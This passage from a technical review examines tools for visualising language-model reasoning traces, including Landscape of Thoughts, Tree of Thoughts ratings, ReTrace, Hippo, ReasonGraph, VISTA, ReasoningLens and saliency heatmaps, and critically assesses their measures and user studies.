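"Speed" measures directness, so the name is misleading. A trace that stood still until its last sentence and then jumped would get the maximum score of 1. The four methods rank in the same order on speed and accuracy.

Consistency is the share of states whose favoured option matches that of the final state. Zhou and colleagues report that it is clearly lower in wrong traces than in right ones, but this is hard to reconcile with an appendix that describes wrong traces as "highly consistent around a wrong option". Evidence is also mixed for the claim that larger models are more consistent. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the largest model scored 0.55 and the other three about 0.40, but on AQuA the smallest and largest models tied at 0.51.

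A control experiment makes high consistency even less impressive. Zhou and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter model write random thoughts, then strung them together after ten AQuA questions. With 16 or 32 of these sentences, consistency was between 0.66 and 0.79, compared with 0.48 for the same model's real traces on AQuA. The comparison is rough because the question samples differ. But a model given irrelevant text would plausibly keep its initial guess, so a steady line on the map could mean only that the guess didn't change.

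The uncertainty measure has a more basic problem. It is the entropy, calculated with natural logarithms, of a feature vector that contains distances instead of probabilities. If three options have perplexities of 2, 2 and 50, two are tied as the model's leading answers, and the formula gives 0.32. If the perplexities are 1, 10 and 10, one option clearly leads, but the formula gives 0.85. With more than two options, measured uncertainty can therefore rise as a model converges on one answer. Zhou and colleagues found that average uncertainty rose for most of the trace and took this as a sign that models were weighing alternatives, but the rise may partly be an artefact of the formula.

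### Predicting which traces are right

Zhou and colleagues also trained a verifier, a small program that estimates from the scores whether a trace ends in the right answer. It is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and its inputs are the feature vectors and the consistency of each state. It never reads the text. The model writes several traces for a question, and the verifier weights their votes:

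ŷ = argmax over c of Σᵢ 1(ŷᵢ = c) × g(trace i)

Here ŷᵢ is the answer from trace *i*, and *g* is the verifier's output for that trace. Training used only 20 questions from each dataset.

With ten traces per question, the verifier improved on a plain majority vote by 0.7 percentage points on AQuA, 1.0 on CommonsenseQA and 6.0 on StrategyQA, and made no difference on MMLU. Each test set had only 50 questions, so most of these gains are too small to mean much. The gain was much larger on StrategyQA with more traces. The plain vote's accuracy stayed around 30% with up to 50 traces per question, while the verifier brought the 3-billion-parameter model to 68% with 40.

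However, StrategyQA's questions are yes-or-no, so random guessing would score about 50%. A majority vote that stays at 30% suggests a systematic fault, such as a bias towards one answer or a failure to read the answers properly. If every response were a readable yes or no, reversing the vote would score about 70%. The scores clearly gave the verifier useful information, but it may have learned to correct this fault without learning to recognise good reasoning.

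All of these results are about models. Zhou and colleagues recruited no participants, so their claim that users can "easily discover" reasoning patterns from the maps is untested. They argue that reading 100 traces at 30 seconds each would take 50 minutes. This supports using some kind of summary, but it doesn't show that people learn the same things from the map as from reading the traces. The colours also depend on knowing which traces were right, which someone deciding whether to trust a new answer doesn't know.

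In one of their examples, a shop marks an appliance up by 60% and then sells it at 20% off, and the question asks how far above wholesale the final price is. The model correctly worked out 28%, and the distance to that option fell to 0.077. Two sentences later it wrote "The answer is C", which was the letter for 36%, and the distance rose to 0.182. The map shows this as a red trace that comes close to the right answer and then veers away. A reader who looked only at the map could miss what the text shows, which is that the model did the arithmetic correctly and then picked the wrong letter.

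### What happens when the scores are flattened

The algorithm t-SNE tries to keep neighbours together. It computes a value Pᵢⱼ for every pair of points, which is high if they are neighbours in the original data, and a matching value Qᵢⱼ for their positions on the page. It then moves the points to make this sum as small as it can:

Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ ÷ Qᵢⱼ)

Points that are far apart in the data have a P close to zero and add almost nothing to the sum, so the algorithm does little to preserve the distance between them. The gap between two clusters in the plot is therefore a poor measure of how different they are.

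Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that t-SNE can produce the same clustered plot from data with strong groups and from data whose groups barely differ, and completely different plots from nearly identical datasets. Their proofs allow almost as many dimensions as there are points, whereas the vectors in *Landscape of Thoughts* have between two and five, so the worst cases may not arise there. But t-SNE can also create false clusters in low dimensions. In *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026), it pulled 1,000 random points on a circle, which has no separate groups, into tightened clusters.

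Zhou and colleagues reply that their main claims rest on the original scores and that two other projection methods, UMAP and PaCMAP, give the same broad picture. That is reassuring about the general pattern, although *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) warns against trusting insights from UMAP plots without experiments to back them up. The reply doesn't cover speed, which they compute from positions on the flattened map.

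*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers often use such plots to confirm hypotheses as well as to explore data, in ways that can lead to spurious interpretations. One remedy is to show where a plot distorts the data. Analysts can use *t-viSNE* (Chatzimparmpas, 2020), an interactive tool, to check how well a plot preserves distances and neighbourhoods.

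For a single question, a designer can often avoid the projection. Three shares that add up to 1 can be plotted exactly as a point in a triangle, so the wallet example could be drawn without distortion. Two shares need only a line, and a chart with one curve per option would work for five. t-SNE is easier to justify for comparing hundreds of traces at once.

### Options the map leaves out

The map shows only the answer options it was given. If the model was reasoning towards $50 in the wallet problem, the display would still place it among $5, $20 and $35. Dividing by the sum also hides whether all the options are unlikely. Perplexities of 2, 4 and 8 give the same vector as 200, 400 and 800, even though in the second case the model would be very unlikely to write any of the options.

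Because open-ended questions don't come with answer options, Zhou and colleagues had a Llama model write three wrong answers for each question, then removed the implausible ones by hand. They reported similar patterns on GSM8K, the collection that includes Betty's problem. They acknowledge that invented answers can be too easy to rule out, which would make the model look more certain of its answer than it was.

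The method also requires the probability of any text the researcher chooses, at every point in the trace. A service that returns probabilities only for the tokens it generated isn't enough, which is why Zhou and colleagues excluded GPT-4 and Gemini. The amount of computation grows quickly, since a 20-sentence trace with five options takes 100 separate scorings.

### When the model rates its own steps

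If the probabilities are out of reach, a designer can ask the model to rate its progress in words. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, used such ratings to steer GPT-4 through problems that it usually failed. One was the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, the search went like this:

1. GPT-4 proposed several first moves, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
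2. A second prompt asked whether each set of remaining numbers could reach 24. GPT-4 tried a few combinations and answered "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It rated every candidate three times.
3. A program turned the ratings into numbers, kept the five best candidates and dropped the rest.
4. The process repeated until one number was left. A correct solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).

In results from May 2023, Tree of Thoughts search solved 74% of 100 hard games, compared with 4% for an ordinary chain of thought. But it did slightly worse than chain of thought in Zhou and colleagues' tests on AQuA.

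A tree of these ratings resembles a beam search tree, but perplexity is calculated from the model's next-token distributions, while a rating such as "impossible" is text that the model generated in response to a prompt. Yao and colleagues asked for each rating three times because they sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so another attempt could have produced "maybe". A display that shows only the final rating hides any disagreement between the attempts.

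The ratings can also be wrong. In a test on small crosswords, GPT-4 sometimes judged words impossible in grids it had already solved. It mistook "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". When Yao and colleagues turned pruning off, the search found solutions to three puzzles it had failed to solve with pruning, but its overall results were worse. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) argues that larger models "excel in generation, not discrimination", which would make the ratings the weaker part of the method.

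*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the Game of 24 with a green path to the solution and red paths for pruned branches. Red means only that the model rated a branch poorly, but readers could easily take it to mean that the branch was a dead end. Yao and colleagues suggest that readable steps make the model's decisions easier to interpret, but they didn't test this on readers. The people in their study compared finished passages of creative writing, preferring the Tree of Thoughts passage in 41 of 100 pairs and the chain-of-thought passage in 21.

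### A smooth path and its causes

The ratings in *Tree of Thoughts* affect the outcome because the program uses them to decide which branches to drop. It is uncertain whether the reasons GPT-4 wrote before giving a rating influenced that rating. The scores in *Landscape of Thoughts* don't affect the answer, because the researchers compute them after the trace is finished.

When a score changes between two neighbouring states, the added sentence caused the change, because nothing else in the input differs. But the final answer may not have depended on that sentence. The model might have reached $5 without it, or a different sentence might have moved the score just as far. A path that stays close to one answer from the start is even more ambiguous, since the model may have settled on the answer early and written the steps to fit. Zhou and colleagues propose identifying such traces by their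 combination of high early confidence and high consistency, but they haven't tested the idea. A deletion test like the one Levy and colleagues ran checks more directly whether a step mattered.

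## Turning long reasoning text into hierarchies, timelines and graphs

Designers can build a display from the text of a reasoning trace without access to the model's probabilities, so this approach works for any model that reveals its trace. People can also read the text without knowing what perplexity is. But a long trace has no chapters or headings, so most of these tools use a second language model to mark where each step begins, label its purpose and summarise it. In the diagram, any mistake the second model makes looks just like a feature of the original reasoning.

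### The usual pipeline

Tools that structure a trace do some or all of the following:

1. Split the text into small units, for example at line breaks or at words such as "wait".
2. Group neighbouring units and label each group by its purpose, such as solving or checking.
3. Write a short summary of each group.
4. Infer links between groups, for example that one passage checks another.
5. Draw the groups as boxes, bars or nodes.
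6. Let the reader click through to the original text.

Fixed rules are enough to split, draw and open the text. Labelling, summarising and linking require interpretation, and few people would do that by hand for thousands of lines, so designers give the work to an annotating model. This model receives only the text of the trace and has no information about the computation that produced it.

### ReTrace on the wallet problem

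ReTrace cuts DeepSeek-R1's trace at every line break and numbers the resulting lines. Gemini 2.5 Pro then assigns each line to one of twelve subphases, which belong to four main phases. The taxonomy comes from earlier research on R1's traces by Marjanović and colleagues, who checked it against human annotation. For the problem about Betty's wallet, the result looks like this:

| Main phase | Available subphases | What R1 wrote |
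|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | Rephrase, Define Goal | Works out $50, $15 and $30 |
| Initial solution | Decomposition & Execution, First Answer, Confidence Qualification | Adds the amounts to get $95 and arrives at $5 |
| Refinement and verification | Pausing to Rethink, Correction, Re-examine, Try Alternative, Abandonment | Repeats the sums, rereads the question, tries an equation, considers whether promised gifts count |
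| Final decision | Stating Confidence, Preparing Output | "I think $5 is correct" |

Gemini returns only line numbers, labels and summaries. A program uses the numbers to fetch R1's own lines, so Gemini can't alter the text that a reader opens. The program also checks the format of Gemini's response, but it can't check whether a label is right.

Felder and colleagues draw the result in two ways. The space-filling view shows each main phase as a coloured block in one quarter of the screen, labelled with its name, a one-sentence summary and the range of lines it covers. Clicking a block enlarges it and shows its subphases, and clicking a subphase shows the original lines. The timeline view arranges the phases from left to right along a bar, and the length of each section shows how many lines the phase contains.

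In the space-filling view of the wallet trace, the one-line final decision gets as large a block as the checking, which fills about 70% of the lines. Felder and colleagues acknowledge that equal blocks may distort how important each phase seems, and add a separate bar chart of the proportions. The timeline shows the proportions directly, but a short phase can be so narrow that it is easy to miss and hard to click.

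Those proportions also depend on R1's formatting, because ReTrace counts all lines equally, whatever their length. "Parents: $15" is one line, and so is a three-sentence calculation of the grandparents' gift. R1 wrote its first recheck as a column of short lines, which makes the checking look longer than it would by word count. Someone who takes the bar as a measure of effort could be misled even if every label is correct.

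### When a label and its text disagree

Gemini labelled two passages "Correction" although R1 changed nothing in either. In one, R1 repeats its arithmetic, and in the other it rereads the wording of the question. The published taxonomy has a separate category, "Re-examine", for rechecking earlier work without making progress, so by its definitions both labels are wrong.

However, Felder and colleagues gave Gemini instructions that differ from their published table. In the instructions, "Correction" covers questioning assumptions and verifying specific calculations as well as fixing mistakes, while "Re-examine" applies when a model gets stuck on something it has already checked. Under this wider definition, Gemini's label for the first recheck is defensible. Felder and colleagues caused much of the problem by naming the category "Correction" when it also includes checks that find no mistakes.

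A similar mismatch occurs at the start of the trace. Gemini labelled R1's opening lines "Define Goal", but they already calculate that Betty has $50 and that her grandparents will give $30. They don't mention the goal, which is to find how much more she needs. Gemini was told that every trace contains the four phases in a fixed order and that only the refinement phase may be empty. It therefore had to label some lines as problem definition, even though R1 began calculating almost immediately.

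Gemini's summaries are more accurate than its labels in both places, so readers who skim the labels get the less accurate account. It summarised the opening lines as calculating the known amounts, and its summary of the second "Correction" begins with "Re-examining". Gemini has to choose each label from a fixed list but can describe whatever is in the text when it writes a summary.

### What the ReTrace study measured

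Felder and colleagues recruited 18 people through a university mailing list, 11 of them from computer science and engineering. Each person worked on three problems, one with raw text, one with the space-filling view and one with the timeline. One problem asked for the number of years between two events in a passage about a medieval war, another asked how many hair clips a girl sold over two months, and the third was a logic puzzle about who lives in which of four houses. The researchers balanced the order of displays and problems across participants and set no time limit.

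| Result | Raw text | Space-filling | Timeline | Significant difference from raw text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of strategy summary, 0 to 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | None reported |
| People who identified verification methods | 14 | 14 | 11 | None reported |
| Verification methods named | 2 | 3 | 3 | None reported |
| Error in estimated share of verification, in percentage points | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Space-filling, p = 0.001 |
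| People who found where R1 became confident | 11 | 13 | 8 | None reported |
| People who judged R1's answer correctly | 17 | 17 | 16 | None reported |
| Confidence in that judgement, 1 to 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | None reported |
| Ease of the task, 1 to 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Timeline, p = 0.016 |
| Workload, 0 to 100 | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 | Space-filling, p = 0.014 |

The figures are medians, except for the counts of people. Felder and colleagues adjusted the p-values for multiple comparisons but didn't report standardised effect sizes, so the medians are the best guide to the size of the differences. Completion times did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that people spent time exploring an unfamiliar interface, or that clicking through the blocks cancelled out any time saved on reading.

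The only significant gain in comprehension was in estimating the share of verification, which is weak evidence of understanding because people could read the share off the display. In two of the three traces, the true figures were 65.3% and 88.3%, so rounding down the displayed number would give an error of exactly 0.3 points, the median error for both views. People reading raw text had to guess a percentage that depended on where Gemini drew the phase boundaries and where R1 put its line breaks, so their larger error partly reflects disagreement with Gemini's way of counting.

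The better strategy summaries are more interesting, although that difference was not significant. Gemini's phase summaries already described R1's strategy in a sentence or two, and participants could have paraphrased them. The raw text had no summaries or headings, and one participant compared it to "a book without chapters". The study therefore can't separate the effect of the diagram from the effect of having a summary. A fourth condition, plain text with Gemini's headings and summaries inserted, would have helped separate the two.

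Answers to the question about confidence show how a structured view can change what people consider the right answer. Four people using the visualisations chose a step in the initial solution, much earlier than the one the researchers had in mind. One of them explained that R1 had solved all three problems by the end of its second phase. This was a perceptive reading of the traces, but it presumably counted as a mistake. The timeline's low score on this question may therefore be due as much to the question as to the display.

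The evidence that the visualisations reduce effort is stronger. Participants rated the timeline as significantly easier than raw text and the space-filling view as significantly less work, and 17 of the 18 preferred one of the two visualisations. Their median usefulness rating was 8 out of 10 for the visualisations and 4 for the raw trace. In interviews, several participants said they noticed how much of the trace R1 had spent rechecking. Felder and colleagues conclude that visualisations of this kind calibrate trust, but the questions were too easy for the results to show any improvement in calibration.

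### Editing the reasoning in Hippo

ReTrace only lets readers inspect a finished trace. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a prototype that also lets people change the reasoning and see a new answer. Hippo is for decisions without a single right answer, where a model may have wrongly assumed something about the user's circumstances or priorities.

Hippo takes the text of R1's reasoning and processes it in four stages:

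1. GPT-4o marks topics and subtopics, which become the nodes of a tree.
2. GPT-4o flags passages where the user's preferences or experience would help, and a program removes questions that closely resemble earlier ones.
3. The user edits, deletes, adds or regenerates nodes, and Hippo puts the revised text back in the place where R1's reasoning normally goes. R1 then writes a new answer.
4. GPT-4o matches sentences in the answer to nodes in the tree, so that hovering over a sentence highlights the related reasoning.

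If someone asks where to go for spring break, for example, R1's reasoning might note that their budget is unknown and include some cheap options. Hippo pauses at that node and prompts the user for the budget. An early prototype paused at every node, but this demanded too much attention, so Pang and colleagues limited the pauses to passages that GPT-4o selects as worth asking about.

These pauses depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which is sometimes wrong. A neuroscientist who tried Hippo after the main study asked how the brain moves memories into long-term storage. R1 wrote that it was a bit fuzzy on one of the mechanisms. GPT-4o treated this gap in R1's knowledge as a question for the user, so Hippo paused for clarification, which the neuroscientist didn't want to give.

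The main study had 16 participants, all of whom used chatbots more than once a week. Each used Hippo for one dilemma and an editable text version of the reasoning for another. One dilemma was about parents who resist help with their finances despite cognitive decline, and the other was about a friend who keeps eating the participant's food. Making the text version editable was a sensible choice, because otherwise Hippo would have won on control almost by definition. Participants then rated their experience from 1 to 7:

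| Average rating | Editable text | Hippo | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning steps | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| Layout made the logic easy to understand | 3.44 | 6.00 | 0.009 |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence in their own decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Would use it in future | 4.00 | 5.25 | 0.089 |
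| Gained useful insights | 5.38 | 6.06 | 0.135 |
| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
| Caution when reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |

Pang and colleagues treat the first five differences as significant and don't mention adjusting for the number of comparisons. Only the differences in control and making sense of the topics would remain significant if the correction that Felder and colleagues used were applied to all nine ratings. The study was also small. The researchers chose the sample size to detect an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, conventionally considered large, so the study could easily have missed smaller effects.

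Every measure in the table is a self-rating. Nobody had to identify an assumption that R1 had made, so a higher rating for awareness of assumptions means only that people felt more aware. The dilemmas have no correct answers, so the study could not test whether Hippo led to better decisions, and greater confidence in a decision is hard to interpret as a benefit.

Besides having a different layout, Hippo asked people for input, which the text version didn't. Participants rarely changed the tree unless a question prompted them, and one said he knew he could edit the text version but didn't know where to start. The questions may have contributed as much as the tree to the feeling of control. Pang and colleagues suggest that the questions increased awareness of assumptions.

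The caution rating is the most relevant to over-trust, and its average doesn't show that participants were evenly split. Seven felt more cautious about Hippo's answer, seven felt less cautious and two were neutral. One participant said that after working through the reasoning, he trusted the answer to reflect his feedback. That trust is reasonable if he means R1 would take his comments into account, but it doesn't make the advice any better.

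Unlike a static diagram, Hippo lets users edit R1's reasoning and get a new answer. When a participant added that her friend tends to "gaslight a little", the new answer included advice on what to do if the friend gaslights. Her words were part of R1's input, so they very probably caused the change. But this doesn't show that the original answer depended on the node she edited, and two runs can also differ by chance.

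Chang, Srinivasan and Palani (2026) chose different units for editing. In their interactive system, Criticality, users can inspect and change elements such as the purpose, assumptions and inferences. A fixed list of elements makes it obvious where to look for an assumption. But as the wallet trace showed, a model annotating from a fixed list may fill a category even if nothing in the text belongs there.

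### Parsing formatted answers and long conversations

A designer can avoid some of this guesswork by asking the original model to mark its own steps. In *ReasonGraph* (Li, Shareghi and Collier, 2025), the model writes its steps between tags, and a rule-based program turns the tagged text into a diagram. The tool covers six prompting or search methods. Four produce sequences: chain of thought, least-to-most, self-refine (in which the model revises a first attempt) and self-consistency (a majority vote over several chains). The other two, Tree of Thoughts and a form of beam search, produce branches.

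Asking the model to tag its steps means the program doesn't have to guess where each one begins. But the request is part of the input, so it may change how the model reasons. ReasonGraph's beam search display also differs from generAItor's trees of next-token probabilities. Each node in ReasonGraph is a whole reasoning step with a score, and the platform reads the steps from formatted text. A high score on a node doesn't necessarily mean the model gave that wording a high probability.

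ReasonGraph has a separate mode for the long traces of reasoning models, in which each node has a short name and a summary. Blue nodes are questions, green ones are answers, yellow ones are refinements and red ones are key insights or breakthroughs. Whether a node is a breakthrough is a matter of interpretation, but the colour presents it as if it were as definite as the boundary of a step.

Li and colleagues evaluated ReasonGraph by asking junior and senior users, some beginners and some experienced, to rate it from 1 to 5. The average rating for accuracy was 4.9, which the paper describes as "near-perfect accuracy" in parsing. This figure averages users' opinions of parsing, graph generation and code, so it doesn't mean that 98% of steps were parsed correctly. ReasonGraph scored 4.65 for functionality, compared with 1.65 for plain text, but functionality included the range of models and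 the visualisation of outputs, which put plain text at a clear disadvantage. Their usability scores were almost equal, at 4.75 and 4.7. Li and colleagues also claim that the platform reduces cognitive load and helps people identify errors, but they didn't test either claim.

*Beyond the Black Box* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents VISTA, a tool for multi-turn conversations, where a mistake may come from something the model read much earlier. VISTA uses a language model to parse the whole session into a "reasoning dependency tree", meant to show which earlier information each step relies on. Researchers can then change any message in the history and rerun the conversation from there, with the same model or another one.

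The paper's only case study uses TurnBench, a game in which a model must work out a three-digit code by testing guesses against several hidden rules. In one session, the model's code failed a rule, but the model left this result out of its deduction. A researcher can use the tree to find the omission, edit the conversation and check whether the model now reasons correctly. This is a sensible way to debug a model and gives more evidence than the tree alone.

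However, the paper goes too far in claiming that a corrected result confirms the cause. If the model samples tokens at random, it might have avoided the mistake on a second attempt without any edit. An edit that points to the neglected result may also act as a hint, which could help even if the model failed for some other reason. Comparing several reruns with and without the edit would give much stronger evidence. The paper reports no user study and no test of how accurately VISTA builds its trees.

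### How often the annotating model is wrong

The wallet trace contains a few questionable labels, but one example can't show how common they are. ReasoningLens, built by a different team from VISTA's, provides the best measurement among these tools. It splits a trace at phrases such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively", then has a language model group the pieces into larger blocks, label each block by type and link the blocks. Zhang and colleagues tested five annotating models on 130 traces, using reference structures that GPT-5.4 wrote and they checked by hand.

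The models gave a block the same type as the reference between 70.9% and 79.5% of the time, with an average of 75%. The types included breaking down the problem, reasoning, giving an intermediate answer, checking and giving the final answer. If the reference is correct, roughly one block in four therefore had the wrong purpose in the diagram. Zhang and colleagues describe this part of their system as consistently robust. The scores were similar across models, but the errors still matter to readers who rely on the labels.

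The measure is also generous, because it only scores blocks that roughly line up with a block in the reference. The test for lining up is

overlap = units in both blocks ÷ units in either block

and a pair counts only if the result is at least 0.5. Suppose the reference has a block covering units 1 to 10, and the annotating model draws one from 6 to 15. They share 5 units out of 15, so the overlap is 0.33. The pair doesn't count as a match, and the badly placed boundary doesn't lower the score for block types.

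A second measure, graph similarity, takes boundaries and links into account indirectly:

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one graph into the other ÷ total nodes and links in both graphs)

The scores ranged from 68.0 to 72.3 out of 100, which still leaves substantial differences between the graphs. Two graphs with five nodes and four links each have 18 nodes and links in total. If they have the same shape but every node and link has the wrong type, nine edits are enough to turn one into the other, so their similarity is still at least 50. A score of 70 corresponds to between five and six edits, which is a lot when each graph has only nine nodes and links.

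The figures might also exaggerate the errors, because some passages have more than one reasonable label and a model that disagrees with GPT-5.4 isn't necessarily wrong. But the human reviewers discarded ambiguous and incoherent cases, so everyday traces are probably harder to annotate than the 130 that remained. ReTrace, Hippo and VISTA use other models and categories, so their error rates could be higher or lower, and none of their papers reports an error rate.

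Summaries can distort a trace in a way that neither measure would detect. R1 ended its work on the wallet problem with "I think $5 is correct", but Gemini's summary described R1 as "confidently stating" the answer. Earlier, the trace had expressed doubt about whether to include money that Betty hadn't yet received. Gemini's summary of the whole verification phase omits this doubt and describes a rigorous check by several methods, all of which confirmed the result. The doubt about how to interpret the question may be the most useful part of the phase for someone deciding whether to trust the answer.

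Links are the easiest part of a structure to invent, because a trace often doesn't state what a step depends on. Hippo links the answer to the tree by similarity of meaning, and Pang and colleagues acknowledge that these links don't show causes. In the wallet trace, R1 reaches or repeats the figure of $5 six times. A sentence in the answer saying that Betty needs $5 could match any of those passages, and similarity can't determine which of them mattered. Even if all the links between passages were correct, the trace might not reflect the model's computation.

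All the tools that rely on an annotating model let readers open the original text behind a block, but this is only a partial safeguard because readers must first suspect a problem. In the exploratory study for ReTrace, all four experts began with the summaries and opened only selected details, and one said he would leave the other boxes closed. A misleading summary is most dangerous when it sounds complete, because the reader then has no reason to look further.

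### What trees, timelines and graphs preserve

Even with perfect labels and summaries, a designer has to choose which relationships the layout will show.

| Layout | What it preserves | What it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Tree or nested blocks | Which details belong to which topic or phase | The exact order, and returns to an earlier topic |
| Timeline | The order and relative length of phases | Connections between distant steps |
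| Node-link graph | Which steps use, check or replace other steps | A simple reading order, once there are many links |

Trees need particular care because readers can easily misinterpret the branches. In a beam search tree, the branches are alternative texts, but in Hippo they are topics within a single text that R1 wrote from beginning to end. Someone who has used both tools might think R1 explored the topics separately and chose between them. Because R1 may discuss a topic in several paragraphs, Hippo also groups text by topic. This shortens the tree, but it can hide that R1 kept returning to a topic, which might be a sign of uncertainty.

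Timelines avoid this problem by following the order of the text, but ReTrace's fixed phases limit the benefit. If a model abandons its first solution, redefines the problem and starts again, Gemini must put all of that into the refinement phase, because the instructions don't allow a return to an earlier phase. The reader would see a long period of checking instead of a fresh start.

A node-link graph could show such a return, and unlike the other layouts, it could also show whether R1's checks on the wallet problem are independent of its original sum. R1 appears to confirm its answer by several methods, including an equation, but the equation uses the same $50, $15 and $30 as the original sum. If R1 had misunderstood "twice as much as her parents", the equation would have repeated the mistake. Arrows from the opening lines to each check would make the shared numbers visible, whereas a timeline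 shows only that R1 spent a long time checking.

Felder and colleagues built a node-link version of ReTrace and tested it in their exploratory study with three machine-learning specialists and one visualisation researcher. One expert liked following the arrows. The others preferred the clear order of the timeline and the overview in the space-filling view. In dense traces, crossing links and the need to search the screen outweighed any advantage, so the researchers left the graph out of the main study. They also note that R1's traces rarely divide into separate paths, so there is less reason to draw them as a graph.

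That was probably the right decision for a general reader, but it rests on the opinions of four people who used an early prototype. The study's questions were also about strategy, confidence and the amount of verification, and a reader can answer those without following how one number depends on another. A graph might have worked better for tracing a wrong figure back to its source, which is what the system in *When the Chain Breaks* is designed to do.

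A graph is only useful if readers know what the arrows mean. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) distinguishes 8 types of node and 14 types of link, because existing schemes for analysing prose rarely cover a writer checking earlier work. It also notes that a model generates text from left to right, so an earlier step can't depend on a later one. In the reference graphs for ReasoningLens, an ordinary reasoning arrow points forward to the next step, while a "check" arrow points back to the answer being checked. A reader who took every arrow to mean "leads to" would get some relationships backwards.

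More detailed links give the annotating model more chances to be wrong and the reader more to learn. Whether the extra detail is worth it depends on the task. The studies of ReTrace and Hippo can't answer this question because neither compared a graph with text in its main experiment. Experiments on Graphionale and iGraph provide more direct evidence. iGraph is one of the interfaces that Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*.

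## What heatmaps over text mean and how people read them

A heatmap keeps the original text and colours each word by its saliency score, so no second model has to label or summarise the text. The score represents the word's influence on the output, not token probability. Researchers compute it in several ways, which can colour the same sentence very differently. People also read the colours less consistently than designers tend to assume.

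### Three sources of colour

Attention weights require the least extra computation of any source of heatmap values, because the model already computes them. Current language models are transformers, a type of network whose layers each contain several attention heads. For each token it processes, a head assigns weights that add up to 1 to that token and the ones before it, then passes on a weighted average of the information stored at their positions. A designer can colour the text using one head's weights or an average across many heads.

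A gradient measures how much the output would change if the input changed very slightly. It can miss an important word if the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 without *x*. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients on the way from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input x:

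IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here F is the output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the flat example, the method gives *x* a score of 1. The scores for all inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. For text, the baseline often replaces each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network, with zeros. The formula gives one score per number in the embedding, so someone has to decide how to combine them into one score per word.

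The most direct way to measure a word's importance is to remove it, run the model again and record how far the output score falls. This takes an extra run for every word. The shortened text may also be unlike anything the model saw in training, so the score could fall because the text is strange rather than because the word mattered.

### Four words and three rankings

Imagine a tiny classifier that scores how negative a film review is, and a review that reads "dull, boring, noisy film". Each word has an attention weight and a strength, and multiplying them gives the evidence it contributes. "Dull" and "boring" make much the same complaint, so the classifier caps their combined evidence at 0.6:

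F = min(0.6, dull + boring) + noisy + film

| Word | Attention weight | Strength | Evidence | Integrated gradients | Fall in F when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 |
| boring | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 | **0.36** | 0 |
| noisy | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | **0.20** |
| film | **0.4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The full review scores 0.8. Removing "boring" doesn't change the score, because "dull" still supplies 0.6. Removing "noisy" lowers the score to 0.6. Integrated gradients raises all the strengths together from zero. "Dull" and "boring" reach their cap 40% of the way, after which their gradients are zero, so the integrated-gradients score for "boring" is 3 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.36.

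Each method ranks a different word first, and none of the rankings is wrong. "Film" has the highest attention weight but carries no evidence. Removing one word at a time misses "dull" and "boring" because the remaining word supplies the same evidence, although removing both would lower the score by 0.6. The deletion test that Levy and colleagues ran on reasoning traces can miss repeated facts for the same reason. Researchers can reduce this problem by removing random sets of words and averaging the effects. In the film review, that would give 0.3 to "dull", 0.3 to "boring" and 0.2 to "noisy". The example keeps the attention weights fixed, whereas a real model would recalculate them after each removal.

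The choice of method is partly a matter of convention. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients attribute the whole output to x₁, while another method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be added, attributes half to each. They call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective". They had also argued that a few desirable properties single out their method, but other researchers found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, proved that several revised sets of properties do single it out. Someone who wants those properties has good reason to use the method, but the proof doesn't show that the highlighted words are the ones a reader is looking for.

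### Generated text needs a grid

A classifier produces one output, so one row of colours can describe it. A language model makes a new prediction for every token, and each prediction has its own scores. Suppose R1 answers "Betty needs 5 more", and a designer scores four words from the question for each word of the answer. With invented numbers, the grid might look like this:

| Word in the answer | "Betty" | "more" | "half" | "twice" |
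|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betty | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| needs | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| more | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A heatmap of the averages would colour "Betty" most strongly, because her name helped produce most of the sentence. It would make "half" and "twice" the palest, although they account for nearly all of the "5", the only part of the answer most people would want to check.

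Removal scores can also miss a word's influence. A word's effect on the log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of its effects on the individual tokens. If the word raises the log-probability of one token and lowers that of another by the same amount, the effects cancel and the word gets no colour.

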